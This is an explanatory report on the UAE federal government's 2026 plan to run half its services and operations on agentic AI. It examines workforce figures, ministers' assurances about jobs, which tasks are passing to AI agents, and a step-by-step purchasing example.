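# What the UAE's plan to run half its government on AI agents means for civil servants

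## The plan and the workforce it covers

On 23 April 2026, the federal Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates, announced that it would move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI means AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, rather than only answering questions. Officials say the federal government has 80,000 employees. The Cabinet did not say in April how many of them it would need after the two years.

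### The announcement of 23 April

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Prime Minister, chaired the Cabinet meeting and presented the plan as a directive from the President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. In the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the Prime Minister speaks of "autonomous execution and decision-making" and describes AI as the government's "executive partner". The stated aims of lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services are ordinary for a government computing project, but the plan is unusual in how much of the government it covers and how short its timeline is.

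Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a Vice President and Deputy Prime Minister, oversees the plan. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs the body that directs it, which began as a taskforce and is now called the National Committee for the Agentic AI Project. Ministries and other federal entities are to adopt AI agents (systems that each do a particular job, such as reviewing tax returns) in phases, with assessments of performance and impact along the way.

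In April, the government promised to train all federal employees to use AI tools. It also promised to judge ministers and directors general, who decide how quickly their offices change, on how fast and how well they introduce agents.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Unlike a chatbot, which only produces an answer, an AI agent can also look up a record, fill in a form, send it on and check later for a response. According to the UAE Government's public portal (2026), applicants previously had to find the right service and complete each step themselves. With an agent, they state what they need in ordinary words, and the software identifies the service, collects the available information, takes the actions it is permitted to take and follows the request through.

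The UAE has been putting government services online for about twenty years, first through websites, then through mobile phones and a shared digital identity called UAE Pass. A more recent programme, Government Services 2.0, began offering services proactively. But these systems mostly let people do online what they had done at a counter. An applicant or official still had to move each case from one step to the next, and that work is a fair part of many civil servants' jobs.

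The Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR), which sets personnel policy for federal entities, has built both a chatbot and an AI agent for government staff. Roughly, a chatbot explains how to do a task, such as requesting a salary certificate, and an agent does it for the employee. FAHR's chat assistant, Hamad, gave technical support and advice on FAHR's services and held 192,907 conversations in 2023, according to FAHR's *Annual Report 2023* (2025). Its later HR agent, announced in *UAE Government Launches HR AI Agent* (2025), reads employees' data in Bayanati, the federal personnel system, and processes transactions for them.

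In practice the distinction is less clear. FAHR was already connecting Hamad to the personnel system in 2023 so that staff could complete procedures through it. An agency that wanted to look advanced could probably call many existing systems agentic without changing them much.

### Federal government and emirate governments

The plan applies only to the federal government. Each of the seven emirates has its own government, which hires its own staff and can run its own AI programme. The Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR) regulates employment in federal entities, as the UAE Government's *Human resources budget* sets out, while a separate ministry regulates the private sector.

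Dubai's government human resources department counts 12,571 Emirati women on the government's staff, 54.7 per cent of its Emirati employees, according to Dubai Eye's *Emirati women strengthen Dubai Government's talent base*. That puts the Emirati total at about 23,000, none of whom fall under the federal plan set in April. Sharjah's ruler approved 3,000 jobs for citizens in that emirate's government for 2026, according to the Sharjah Government Media Bureau's *حاكم الشارقة يعتمد خطة توظيف 2026 بـ 3000 فرصة عمل للكوادر المواطنة* (2026), published in June, two months after the federal Cabinet set its target. Abu Dhabi has a separate and earlier goal of becoming the world's first AI-enabled government by 2027, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*.

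The federal and emirate governments are easy to confuse because the federal Prime Minister is also the ruler of Dubai, and Dubai's media office published the federal announcement. Even an accurate story about AI in a Dubai or Abu Dhabi department may not be evidence about federal employees.

### How many people work for the federal government

The UAE Ministry of Finance's *UAE Federal Budget Yearbook* (2026) lists 59 federal entities, 22 ministries and 37 independent bodies, with a budget of 92.4 billion dirhams (about $25 billion). The number of people who work in them is surprisingly hard to determine.

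The current official figure for the workforce is "over 80,000", which comes from the training programme that accompanies the plan (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). But in September 2025 FAHR said that its HR agent would serve "more than 50,000 employees across the UAE Federal Government", and its annual report for 2023 described a training platform for more than 65,000 federal staff.

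No official has explained the gap between 50,000 and 80,000. The most likely explanation is that the figures cover different groups of entities. The HR agent works from data in Bayanati, the personnel system, so its 50,000 users may be the staff of entities that operate Bayanati, while the 80,000 may also include staff of entities that are only linked to it. In FAHR's *Federal government employees have carried out 10 million HR procedures independently* (2024), an official put the number of ministries and federal entities that use Bayanati at 49. The Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad gives the same figure and adds 18 entities that are only linked to the system. FAHR has long treated the two groups separately. Its statistical bulletin for the third quarter of 2016, *النشرة الإحصائية للموارد البشرية في الحكومة الاتحادية* (2016), has one set of figures for entities that operate Bayanati and another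 for independent entities linked to it.

That fits, but it is an inference. There is one more reason to doubt that 50,000 was ever the whole workforce. Dubai Eye's *Most Emirati employees in government entities are women* carries a FAHR count of 57,109 Emirati citizens in federal entities, before adding a single foreigner. (The count is for June of a year that the broadcaster did not give, so it may be some way out of date.)

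In mid-2016 FAHR counted 97,891 people in ministries and federal entities. If that count and the 80,000 figure cover the same kinds of staff, the federal government shrank by up to 18,000 people in the decade before agents could have replaced anybody. So a lower headcount in 2028 would not by itself show that AI had caused the fall.

Outsiders may struggle to see such a fall. At the start of 2026, FAHR's open-data page, *Numbers & Statistics*, offered monthly reports on resolved help requests and figures on website traffic, but no current headcount and no breakdown by nationality.

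### Who the employees are

If the federal workforce is 80,000, the 57,109 Emiratis would make up about seven in ten employees, with foreigners making up the rest. This is a rough estimate because the two figures may come from different years.

FAHR breaks down only the Emiratis by occupation. About 61 per cent of them, or 34,714, held specialist and professional jobs. Another 16,539 held what FAHR calls executive roles, which presumably means administrative staff rather than senior officials, since FAHR counts 2,421 leaders and managers separately. Women made up 55 per cent of the total, and the largest age group was 30 to 39.

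Many of the 80,000 federal employees, including teachers and nurses, do not work in typical government offices. Staff of the Emirates Schools Establishment, which runs public schools, carried out about 35,574 personnel procedures on FAHR's smartphone app in 2023, more than the staff of any other entity. The Finance Ministry's yearbook shows allocations of 16.89 billion dirhams for education and 5.65 billion for health, though spending is a poor guide to staff numbers.

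The federal government still depends on foreigners to fill many of its posts. Federal entities filled 3,971 posts in 2024, 2,214 with citizens and 1,757 with non-citizens, according to a parliamentary report described in Gulf Today's *Only 56% Emiratisation could be realised last year says federal report* (2025). ("Emiratisation" is the policy of moving citizens into jobs that foreigners would otherwise hold.) The citizens' share had been about half in each of the three previous years. The report attributes the continued hiring of non-citizens to shortages in education, health and engineering, and to a federal salary scale that dates from 2012.

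The government also has many empty posts. It created 6,200 positions in the 2024 budget and left 2,229 of them unfilled. For 2026 the number of vacancies rose to 7,842 (Gulf Today, *Over 7800 federal jobs await citizens in 2026 says FNC report*, 2025), nearly a tenth of 80,000. So the government began the plan short of staff, at least on paper, and agents could take over work in some offices without displacing anyone.

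### Why these jobs matter to citizens

The UAE's 80,000 federal employees make up less than 1 per cent of people working in the country. Rasheed reported in *UAE among world's lowest in unemployment as labour force hits record* that the 2024 labour force survey found 9.2 million people in work, 85 per cent of them in the private sector.

The proportions are very different among working Emiratis, most of whom had government jobs in 2019. GLMM's *UAE*, a table that a research programme on Gulf labour markets drew from that year's official survey, shows that 40.5 per cent worked for the federal government and 37.7 per cent for the governments of the emirates. Only 8 per cent worked in the private sector. Among non-Emiratis, 1.9 per cent worked for the federal government.

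The survey puts 3.8 per cent of all workers in the federal government, which would match 80,000 people only if the UAE had about 2.1 million workers. It has several times as many. The statisticians must have used a wider definition of federal employment than FAHR does, probably by counting soldiers, though the figures come with no notes on method. The percentages are also out of date. More than 190,000 Emiratis had private-sector jobs by mid-2026, according to Gulf News' *Number of Emirati women in private-sector jobs rises 128 per cent*. No newer split is available because the statistics centre stopped publishing the survey by nationality in 2020, as GLMM notes.

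Even with those caveats, government work is a large part of how Emirati families earn a living. Government jobs are also better protected than private-sector jobs. *The United Arab Emirates' labour market*, a London School of Economics paper, finds employment rules "significantly more favourable in the public sector".

When members of the Federal National Council, the UAE's consultative parliament, discussed the 2024 hiring figures, several argued that citizens have a right to any position they can fill, Gulf Today reported. One member complained that money for vacant posts went back to the treasury while graduates sat on waiting lists. A government that cut citizens' posts because software could do the work would be acting against that view and its own policy of Emiratisation, neither of which protects foreign employees.

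### What the 50% target leaves undefined

"Sectors, services and operations" are three different units. In ordinary use, a sector is a whole field of government, such as health, a service is something a person applies for, such as a permit, and an operation is a piece of work inside an agency, such as checking an invoice. Running half of the sectors on AI agents is therefore different from running half of the services or operations, and none of these units measures the number of jobs.

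Officials have worded the 50% target in different ways. In April the Prime Minister spoke of "sectors and services", while the text around his remarks added operations. The National reported the target that day as half of government services. By August the wording was "operations, services, and tasks", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In October Omar Al Olama, the minister of state responsible for AI, spoke of half of federal services, according to Khalil's *عمر العلماء* (2026).

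The choice of unit makes a large difference, as FAHR's smartphone app shows. In 2023 the app offered 42 services, and staff completed about 254,000 procedures through it. The five most popular services, including leave requests and corrections to attendance records, accounted for about 250,000 of those. If FAHR handed any 21 services to agents, that would count as half of services, but agents would handle at least 98 per cent of procedures if the 21 included the popular five and less than 2 per cent if they included none of them.

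With its April announcement, the Cabinet also published no baseline list of services or operations, and it did not say when one of them counts as transformed. It is therefore unclear whether a service has moved to agentic AI if an agent prepares a file and an official then approves it. The phrase "autonomous execution" suggests that it has not, but the portal's description of authorised actions, with human support when needed, suggests that it might have. If such services count, the government could reach 50 per cent and leave most civil servants' work much as it was.

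The deadline is also imprecise. Two years from the announcement is April 2028, but the UAE Government portal has "by 2028", which could mean the end of 2027 or any time in 2028. In October, Al Olama gave the deadline as "the next two years", which runs to October 2028, and Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, still wrote "within two years" in late November. Most likely people are repeating the April phrase and still counting from April. April 2028 is the sensible date to hold the government to, since the Cabinet called two years the plan's "defined timeline" in the original announcement.

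### Main steps from April to early December 2026

- 23 April: The Cabinet announces the 50% target.
- June: The government steps up its work on agents across federal entities, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE Government accelerates adoption of Agentic AI*.
- 10 August: ANI reports a National Committee workshop for more than 100 federal officials.
- 2 September: The government portal presents the National Committee's guide to designing services with agentic AI.
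- 3 September: A new system of federal government starts to take effect, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تعيد رسم ملامح العمل الحكومي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).
- 14 October: Khalil reports Al Olama's account of a federal "control tower" that logs what agents do.
- November: The Cabinet approves an agentic AI strategy and FedAI, a shared platform for building and running agents, as Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, reports.
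- 27 November: Seventeen partners join the programme, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026), and Ata reports that nine technology companies will help to train staff.

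## What officials have said about jobs

The clearest official statement about federal jobs is that agentic AI "does not replace people". Mohammad Al Gergawi, who chairs the National Committee, made that point in May 2026 and again in June, and other ministers have talked about employees and AI agents working as a team. No minister appears to have said how many employees the government will need once agents do half of its work, or promised not to dismiss anyone.

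### The Prime Minister in April and May

Some of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid's remarks of 23 April, as published by Dubai Media Office, could alarm civil servants, and others could reassure them. He said today's AI models can "run an independent series of actions without human intervention" and that AI will be the government's "executive partner". Near the end, he said the principle that "people come first" had not changed.

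Employees can learn little about their own posts from either phrase. "Without human intervention" describes what AI models can do in general, although the plan has a similar aim of "autonomous execution and decision-making". "People" most likely means the public, since he then talked about improving people's lives and building a faster, more responsive government.

Elsewhere in the speech he was more specific about employees, saying the government would "support all federal government employees to master AI tools" and build up their ability to manage the project over the next two years. This promise of training for everyone does not cover what happens to them afterwards. His criteria for judging ministers do not mention staff numbers, so on those criteria alone a minister neither gains nor loses by cutting posts.

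"Our teams are leading this national transformation," Mohammed bin Rashid said on 12 May, when Al Gergawi briefed him on progress. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, also gives the aim as AI models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently". These statements are compatible if employees decide which tasks to hand over and agents then carry them out. But that role belongs to the people who design and supervise the system, and an employee who processes applications cannot know whether she will be one of them.

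Six days later the Cabinet approved training for 80,000 employees, "from ministers and senior executives to new joiners", according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The mention of new joiners suggests that federal entities will keep hiring, though it could just mean recent hires. The Cabinet also told each entity to set targets and indicators to raise productivity, but did not say whether entities should produce more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer.

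### Al Gergawi and the capacity of 800,000 employees

On 20 May, at a retreat in Abu Dhabi for more than 400 senior officials, Al Gergawi gave the fullest account of what the plan means for staff. He said AI frees people to create and innovate rather than replacing them, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026), which carries the state news agency's report. He said using an agent is "like having an additional team member who executes the tasks you assign".

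He was speaking to people who assign tasks. A manager with a short-staffed team would welcome an extra member, who takes nobody's place, but a junior official who now carries out those tasks might reasonably wonder what work will be left for her.

He also said that "AI gives people the most valuable thing they have, which is time", and his examples of how they might use it began with family and entrepreneurship. Both mostly happen outside the office, but he was probably talking about people in general rather than about federal working hours. If an agent saves an official three hours a day, the government can shorten the official's day, fill the hours with other work or employ fewer officials. Al Gergawi did not say which it would do.

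The speech also set a target for the plan's training track, under which the 80,000 federal employees are to become experts in agentic AI with "a combined productive capacity equivalent to 800,000 employees". That wording is the news agency's description of the track, not a direct quotation. The minister said that agentic AI "enables us to multiply their efficiency in the right way".

The target amounts to a tenfold gain for the average employee, while the studies Al Gergawi cited in the same speech put the gain at more than 40 per cent in some sectors. The report of his speech does not define productive capacity or explain how the government would measure it.

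The 800,000 figure is the closest that a federal official has come to saying that the workforce will keep its present size, since it assumes that all 80,000 current employees stay. It is weak evidence, however, because it is an aim for a training programme and nobody has presented it as a staffing plan. The same ratio would also let 8,000 people do the work that 80,000 do now, though no official has drawn that conclusion. Whether the government would need fewer staff depends largely on how much more work it wants done, such as more inspections or quicker permits. If it wanted only a little more, it would have staff to spare.

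Al Gergawi also said that training would count towards promotions, appointments and appraisals, so an employee who fails to learn the new tools could fall behind even if no agent takes her job.

On the same day, the government launched its first four agents and described most of them as helping staff. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* says the procurement agent "supports procurement teams", the customer service agent helps staff find information quickly, and the technical support agent helps IT teams fix faults. It describes the tax auditing agent as a way to get faster and better audits, and does not mention auditors. This is launch publicity, so it is better evidence of how officials want people to see the agents than of how offices will use them.

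### Federal statements from June to November

On 10 June Al Gergawi was still speaking generally, about AI capabilities that "support employees", as Aletihad (2026) reported. On 19 June he repeated his assurance to government employees themselves, at a Dubai workshop for 600 staff of his own ministry and the Presidential Court, the office that serves the President. "Agentic AI does not replace people, it makes them more capable," he said, according to Aletihad's *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership’s vision* (2026).

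At that workshop, both organisations also went beyond the 50 per cent target. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to convert 75 per cent of its operations, services and specialised functions to agentic AI, and the Presidential Court plans to do the same for 75 per cent of its services. Haitham Al Rais, the National Committee's secretary-general, said the ministry's plan would let employees "concentrate on higher-value work", but he did not say whether there would be enough of it to occupy everyone.

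Ohood Al Roumi, the minister who leads the training track, also spoke at the workshop. She reportedly said that employees and agents would "collaborate as one team" and that staff should develop both their digital and their human skills. Her reported remarks did not cover staff numbers, a subject on which a statement from her would carry unusual weight because she also chairs FAHR.

The slogan "Human leads, AI enables" comes from the National Committee's August workshop for federal officials. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, an article by the news agency ANI, credits it to Huda Al Hashimi, the deputy minister who runs the plan's strategy track, in a highlighted quotation, but the body of the article describes it only as the workshop's guiding principle. The slogan is about who is in charge, and because one person can lead a few agents or hundreds,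 it is compatible with almost any number of staff. The officials also discussed how to eliminate duplicated work between federal entities. Governments were using duplication as a reason to merge teams long before they had AI.

In October Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, told a panel in Dubai that a federal "control tower" records what agents do and how they reach decisions, and that both AI systems and employees can audit those records continuously, Khalil reported. This gives some employees a more definite role, checking agents, although they will share that work with software.

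The most recent statements came on 27 November, when the government announced its training partnerships. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who oversees the plan, wrote on X that the aim was to equip "our national cadres" with the skills of the future and to use AI to improve government performance. Al Gergawi and Al Roumi made similar statements, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تطلق شراكات استراتيجية لتدريب 80 ألف موظف في «الذكاء الاصطناعي»* (2026). In the UAE, "national" staff usually means citizens. The training is for all 80,000 employees, but perhaps three in ten are foreigners, who may not be much reassured by a promise to national talent.

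The official Arabic term for agentic AI, *الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد*, literally means "assistant artificial intelligence", which is gentler than the English. Arabic accounts are still open about the autonomy, and Al Bayan's September overview of the plan described the models as self-executing and self-directing. The November article describes half of government work moving to models "enhanced" by assistant AI, which sounds milder, but it also uses the older wording without "enhanced". It is too early to conclude from this difference in wording that the policy has changed.

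### Officials in Dubai and Abu Dhabi

Officials of individual emirates have given similar assurances, and some went further than federal officials did. They were speaking about their own governments, so their assurances don't commit any federal entity.

Abdullah Ali Bin Zayed Al Falasi, who heads Dubai's government human resources department, told a forum in June that AI "cannot replace human judgement or assume responsibility for decisions" (Gulf News, *DGHR forum explores how Agentic AI is transforming jobs, public-sector decision-making*). This is a claim about accountability, and it is a stronger argument for keeping the officials who sign off decisions than for keeping the staff who prepare the files.

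Abu Dhabi's officials have said more about what employees would do instead. In July Yasir Al Naqbi (2026) defended the emirate's plan for an "AI native government" in *We need AI to make government more human, not less*. According to the article's summary, the plan, "far from replacing employees", will give them time for "more complex human tasks". In Fast Company Middle East's *His Excellency Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab on the future of AI*, Al Kuttab, chair of the emirate's Department of Government Enablement, described staff moving from routine tasks to policy and work with citizens.

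Abu Dhabi has also published a figure for new jobs, which the federal government does not seem to have done. When Abu Dhabi launched its digital strategy in January 2025, it planned to automate all of its government processes and expected to create more than 5,000 jobs that would support Emiratisation (Sharma, 2025, *Abu Dhabi aims to become world’s first fully AI-native government*). Some or most of those jobs could be in private companies, which would do little to help government clerks.

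### Lower costs and the assurances to staff

The plan's stated aim of lowering operating costs is hard to square with the claim that AI does not replace people, because salaries are an obvious place to look for savings. Officials have not explained how the two fit together or said how much they expect to save. In the official accounts of the May and June events and the November training launch, they talk about efficiency, speed and quality but do not repeat the aim of cutting operating costs, though this may be only a change of emphasis.

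The two aims do not have to conflict. A tax office that handles twice as many returns with the same auditors has halved the staff cost of each return without changing its wage bill. A ministry can also save on rent, printing or outside contracts. But if the government wants to spend less in total, and agents mainly save employees' time, it will eventually have to pay for fewer hours of work.

Dubai's figures show how easily savings of time can be confused with savings of money. Sheikh Hamdan, the emirate's crown prince, has approved 93 agents that are meant to free up 812,000 working hours and save 151 million dirhams, according to *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services* (Saseendran, 2026). That works out at about 186 dirhams ($51) an hour, roughly the hourly cost of an official on 28,000 dirhams a month. The 151 million may therefore simply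 be the freed hours multiplied by a rate of pay. If so, Dubai will save money only if it employs fewer people than it otherwise would have. If the officials stay and do other things, the city gets more work for the same wages, which may well be worthwhile but does not reduce its spending.

### No headcount target and no guarantee

The official accounts of the April and May Cabinet meetings, the May retreat, the June workshop and the November training launch do not mention a headcount target, a hiring freeze or a promise to keep all staff. Two news searches for dismissals connected with the plan, one in Arabic and one in English, also found no headcount target or promise to keep all staff, but there was no separate search for a hiring freeze.

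This silence is poor evidence of whether the government plans to cut jobs. Officials might be waiting to announce cuts, or they might see no need to say that none are planned. It is also quite possible that nobody has decided, since federal entities are still working out which tasks agents can do.

Al Gergawi's assurance that "agentic AI does not replace people" is a general statement about a technology, not a guarantee of jobs. For a guarantee, the employer would have to specify who is covered and for how long, for example by promising that no federal entity will end a permanent employee's contract because of AI before 2030. Employees have whatever protection the law gives them, regardless of what ministers say in speeches.

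### What "not replaced" could mean

The assurance would hold if the federal government kept all its staff and got more work out of them, moved staff to different work, let staff numbers fall by not replacing people who leave, or kept its employees and paid fewer contractors. It could do all of these at once in different offices.

Officials have talked most about getting more from the same staff. Examples include the 800,000 figure, the extra team member and the promise to multiply employees' efficiency.

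Officials have mentioned redeployment only in general terms. Al Rais referred to "higher-value work", and Shamsa Al Falasi of the Presidential Court spoke at the June workshop of the employee changing from a user of tools to a "system driver". Both remarks suggest new duties within an existing job more than a transfer to another post. Federal officials do not appear to have said which posts would change, where people would go or whether they would keep their grade and pay.

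None of the federal statements addresses attrition, although shrinking the workforce that way would be consistent with all of them. The government filled 3,971 posts in 2024, about 5 per cent of a workforce of 80,000. If roughly that many people leave each year (the real number may be quite different), two years without hiring would shrink the workforce by about a tenth, and Al Gergawi could still say truthfully that AI had replaced nobody. The government could also cancel some of its 7,842 vacancies. Either step would mostly hurt applicants, including graduates on waiting lists, whom assurances to existing employees don't protect.

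Officials have not addressed contractors either. People who work for outside suppliers are probably not among the 80,000, so a federal entity could end their work without replacing any federal employees. Two of the first four agents cover customer service and technical support, which governments often outsource. Cutting such contracts could lower operating costs without affecting the federal payroll, but the official accounts of the plan include no figures for the number or cost of contract workers.

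## Which tasks pass from staff to AI agents

The government is giving agents routine office work first, such as purchasing, checking tax returns, finding answers for customers and fixing IT faults. Officials have named these areas but don't seem to have published a list of the tasks employees will stop doing. The best clues to what those tasks are come from how government entities choose work for agents, what the first agents do, and how an ordinary case moves through an office.

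### How entities choose the work

On 18 May the Cabinet approved a list of services to convert in the first phase, according to Dubai Media Office. The list covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, categories that could include almost any public service. The official account does not name any of the services, so an employee who handles residence permits, for example, could not tell from it whether her work was included.

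Ministries and other federal entities choose the rest, through teams led by their own ministers or heads. On 10 June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs brought together more than 300 officials from over 50 entities to start this work. Al Bayan reported that they set out to list the government's services and operations and discussed criteria for choosing which to convert first. These included how many transactions a service handles in a year, how complex it is, who uses it, and how much of the work software already does. The officials also considered whether the procedure is clear and written down, whether the data is up to date, and how the change is expected to affect quality, cost and customer satisfaction.

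Most of these criteria favour repetitive, well-recorded work. The work of a clerk who checks the same six documents in thousands of applications is more likely to pass to an AI agent than that of an adviser who gets a new problem every week. The effect of complexity is unclear because Al Bayan does not report whether officials preferred simple or complicated services.

A service that already runs mostly on software is easier to convert, but staff spend little time on it, so converting it frees few hours. There are many candidates, since federal entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions in 2025 and offered 1,633 digital services, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. To show quick progress, an entity could convert its most automated services and count them towards the 50% target, with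 little change to anyone's job.

After the June workshop, each entity had 90 days to launch one service or operation with agentic AI. It was to choose the service, design how it should run and prepare an implementation plan. These steps end with a plan, although the deadline was for a launch. *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*, an article in Middle East AI News, a newsletter that uses AI in its writing and editing, is also ambiguous. It says in one place that entities must "begin implementing" a service within 90 days, and in another that they must complete a full launch.

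The 90 days ended around 8 September. A day later, the state news agency reported that a ministerial council had reviewed the project's second phase (Aletihad, *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase*, 2026). According to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates federal government AI*, the first phase had gone into building skills and surveying services, operations and tasks, and in the coming phase entities would launch the projects they had submitted. Many of the 90-day projects, perhaps most, were therefore probably not yet running. Even if all 50 or so had been running, and all were digital services, they would have made up only about 3 per cent of the 1,633.

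### How an entity builds an agent

Once an entity has chosen a service, it needs an AI model, a secure place to run it and connections to its own records. FedAI, the shared platform the Cabinet approved in November, is meant to supply these. According to Al Bayan, it includes a gateway where entities can look up approved suppliers, available products, use cases and the requirements for connecting systems. An entity can develop its own agent there or adopt one that another entity already has working.

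The first 17 partners include Emirati companies such as G42 and Core42 and foreign ones such as Microsoft, Google Cloud and Cohere. FedAI also hosts open models, which anyone can download and run, on nationally controlled infrastructure. One purpose is to give staff a supervised alternative to the AI tools they find online. Under the November strategy, the government aims to run at least 90 per cent of its agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure, Gokulan reported.

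Office staff could lose tasks to AI agents sooner if government entities share the agents they build. Every entity pays invoices and records leave, so if one builds a good invoice agent, dozens of others could adopt it within months. Sharing would not speed up the handover of work that only one entity does, such as licensing medicines.

The government must have built its first four agents without FedAI, which came six months later, and officials do not appear to have explained how. The federal digital regulator, TDRA, has also launched a central interface to help government entities use generative AI, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, according to Zawya's *TDRA launches the centralized interface for government generative AI services*.

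The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to assess readiness, train staff and run pilots before fully launching specialised agents in its own offices, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. During a pilot, employees would probably work alongside an agent and check its output while they can still do the job by hand.

The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) also summarises the National Committee's design guide for government entities. Under the guide, an agent takes only authorised actions, and a person helps when needed. Someone therefore has to decide what each agent may do alone and when it must hand over a case. Those decisions will affect an employee's daily work far more than whether the service counts as agentic.

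### The first four agents

The government launched its first four agents on 20 May. The official launch text, protocol.dubai.ae's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026), has one sentence on each agent and describes three of them as helping a team of employees. It does not explain how staff worked before, so the earlier tasks described below are based on such jobs in general and may not match federal practice in every detail.

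Procurement officers find suppliers, ask them for offers, compare the offers and prepare contracts. The procurement agent "streamlines sourcing procedures", which suggests it works mainly on the early steps, finding suppliers and collecting offers. Nothing in the launch text suggests it can choose a supplier or sign a contract, so those decisions presumably stay with officials.

A tax auditor compares a company's return with its invoices and other records, asks the company about any gaps and decides whether it owes more tax. The tax auditing agent is meant to improve "data verification and tax review processes", so it does at least part of the comparing. A person still has to listen to the company's explanation and judge whether it is believable.

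"Customer happiness" is the government's term for customer service. Staff who deal with the public often have to search rules and records while a customer waits. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes an agent that finds the information for them, while the employee still gives the answer. As described, the agent is closer to a good search tool than to a system that carries out a series of actions.

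A bigger change for customer service staff will probably come from Mira, a personal assistant for the public. On 25 November the Cabinet approved Mira as the exclusive platform for federal services, according to Aletihad. It should become available in March 2027 and run with support from FedAI, according to CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026). The customer happiness agent helps employees answer questions, but Mira could answer them without involving an employee. Staff would then get fewer but generally harder questions.

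IT support staff take reports of faults, look for the cause and repair what they can. The technical support agent "manages IT services" and assists technical teams. The word "manages" suggests independent work more strongly than anything else in the four agent descriptions. The agent might reset passwords or restart a failed system by itself and leave unusual faults to technicians, though the launch text gives no examples.

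Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services* describes the retreat as the programme's move to "live operational deployment". The official text supports only the weaker claim that the government launched the agents. It doesn't specify which entities use them or how many cases they handle.

### Internal functions and policy work

At the June workshop, more than 140 officials worked on the government's internal operations, which they divided into ten areas, including human resources, procurement and contracts, finance and administration, internal audit, legislative affairs, technical support and building maintenance. The 50% target applies to federal services and operations as a whole, and Al Bayan's account of the workshop gives no separate quota for any of the ten areas. An entity could therefore move most of its human resources work to AI agents and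 keep its legislative work with staff.

Human resources is probably the furthest along, since FAHR's HR agent was already processing transactions before the plan began. But federal employees had been requesting leave and correcting their attendance records on an app for years, so HR officers had long since stopped entering those requests. For these tasks, the agent mainly saves the employee time.

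In finance, the most obvious task to pass to agents is matching invoices with orders. The Cabinet decided in September to move the federal finance and personnel systems to a newer cloud platform, which should make it easier for agents to use both. In internal audit, agents could create work for staff. Auditors often check only a sample of payments because they lack the time to check them all. An agent could check every payment, and people would then have more suspicious ones to investigate.

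Agents are also moving into senior specialists' work. In August the National Committee started a separate policy and strategy track covering seven areas, including foresight, policies, organisational structures and government performance, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026). In September the Cabinet launched a system of 32 AI advisers for its own meetings. Dubai Media Office reported that they assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects and make recommendations to ministers. Policy analysts normally write such assessments, so a well-paid job that requires a degree is not necessarily safer than a clerk's.

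### What the 75 per cent target covers

The 75 per cent target applies only to the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court, and reports differ on what it covers. Middle East AI News reports that it covers operations, services and specialised functions at both, while Aletihad mentions only services for the Court. Virgin Radio Dubai's *UAE steps up agentic AI drive for next phase of government transformation* says the ministry's target covers its "operations and specialised services".

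None of these versions measures jobs or working hours. Both bodies are also central offices that coordinate policy and support the country's leaders, so they are poor models for an entity that runs schools or hospitals. Their target shows ambition at the top of the government, but it does not mean that agents will take over three quarters of federal work.

### A purchase request, step by step

The table divides a hypothetical purchase of 60 new laptops for a ministry office into steps and shows which parts an agent could take. This illustrative division follows the usual order of public purchasing rather than a federal manual, and a cautious entity would leave more to its officials.

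| Step | What an agent could do | What needs an official |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Fill in the form and check for spare laptops in storage | The manager decides that the team needs them |
| 2. Budget | Find the right budget line and reserve the money | Nothing, unless money is short |
| 3. Specification | Draft it from earlier purchases | An IT official checks that it suits the work and does not favour one brand |
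| 4. Offers | Contact registered suppliers, answer routine questions and chase replies | Nothing in a normal case |
| 5. Comparison | Check that offers are complete and rank them by price and delivery date | A procurement officer weighs anything else, such as a supplier's poor record |
| 6. Award | Prepare the contract | An authorised official chooses the supplier and signs |
| 7. Delivery | Track the shipment and update the inventory | Someone opens the boxes, then counts and tests the laptops |
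| 8. Payment | Match the invoice with the contract and the delivery record | A finance official releases the money |

Officials take part in six of the eight steps, even when nothing goes wrong. But their tasks are mostly short, and the agent does most of the desk work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the procurement officer used to spend ten hours on a purchase like this, eight on forms, emails and comparison tables and two on judgement. With an agent she might spend three hours, still two on judgement and one on checking the agent's work. She could then handle about three purchases in the time one used to take. The ministry could truthfully say that a person had approved every contract, but keeping an official in the process does little to protect the number of officials.

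Faster purchasing could well leave a ministry with more procurement officers than it needs, since it won't need three times as many laptops just because they are easier to buy. A tax authority could more easily keep all its staff busy, because it usually has time to audit only a small share of returns.

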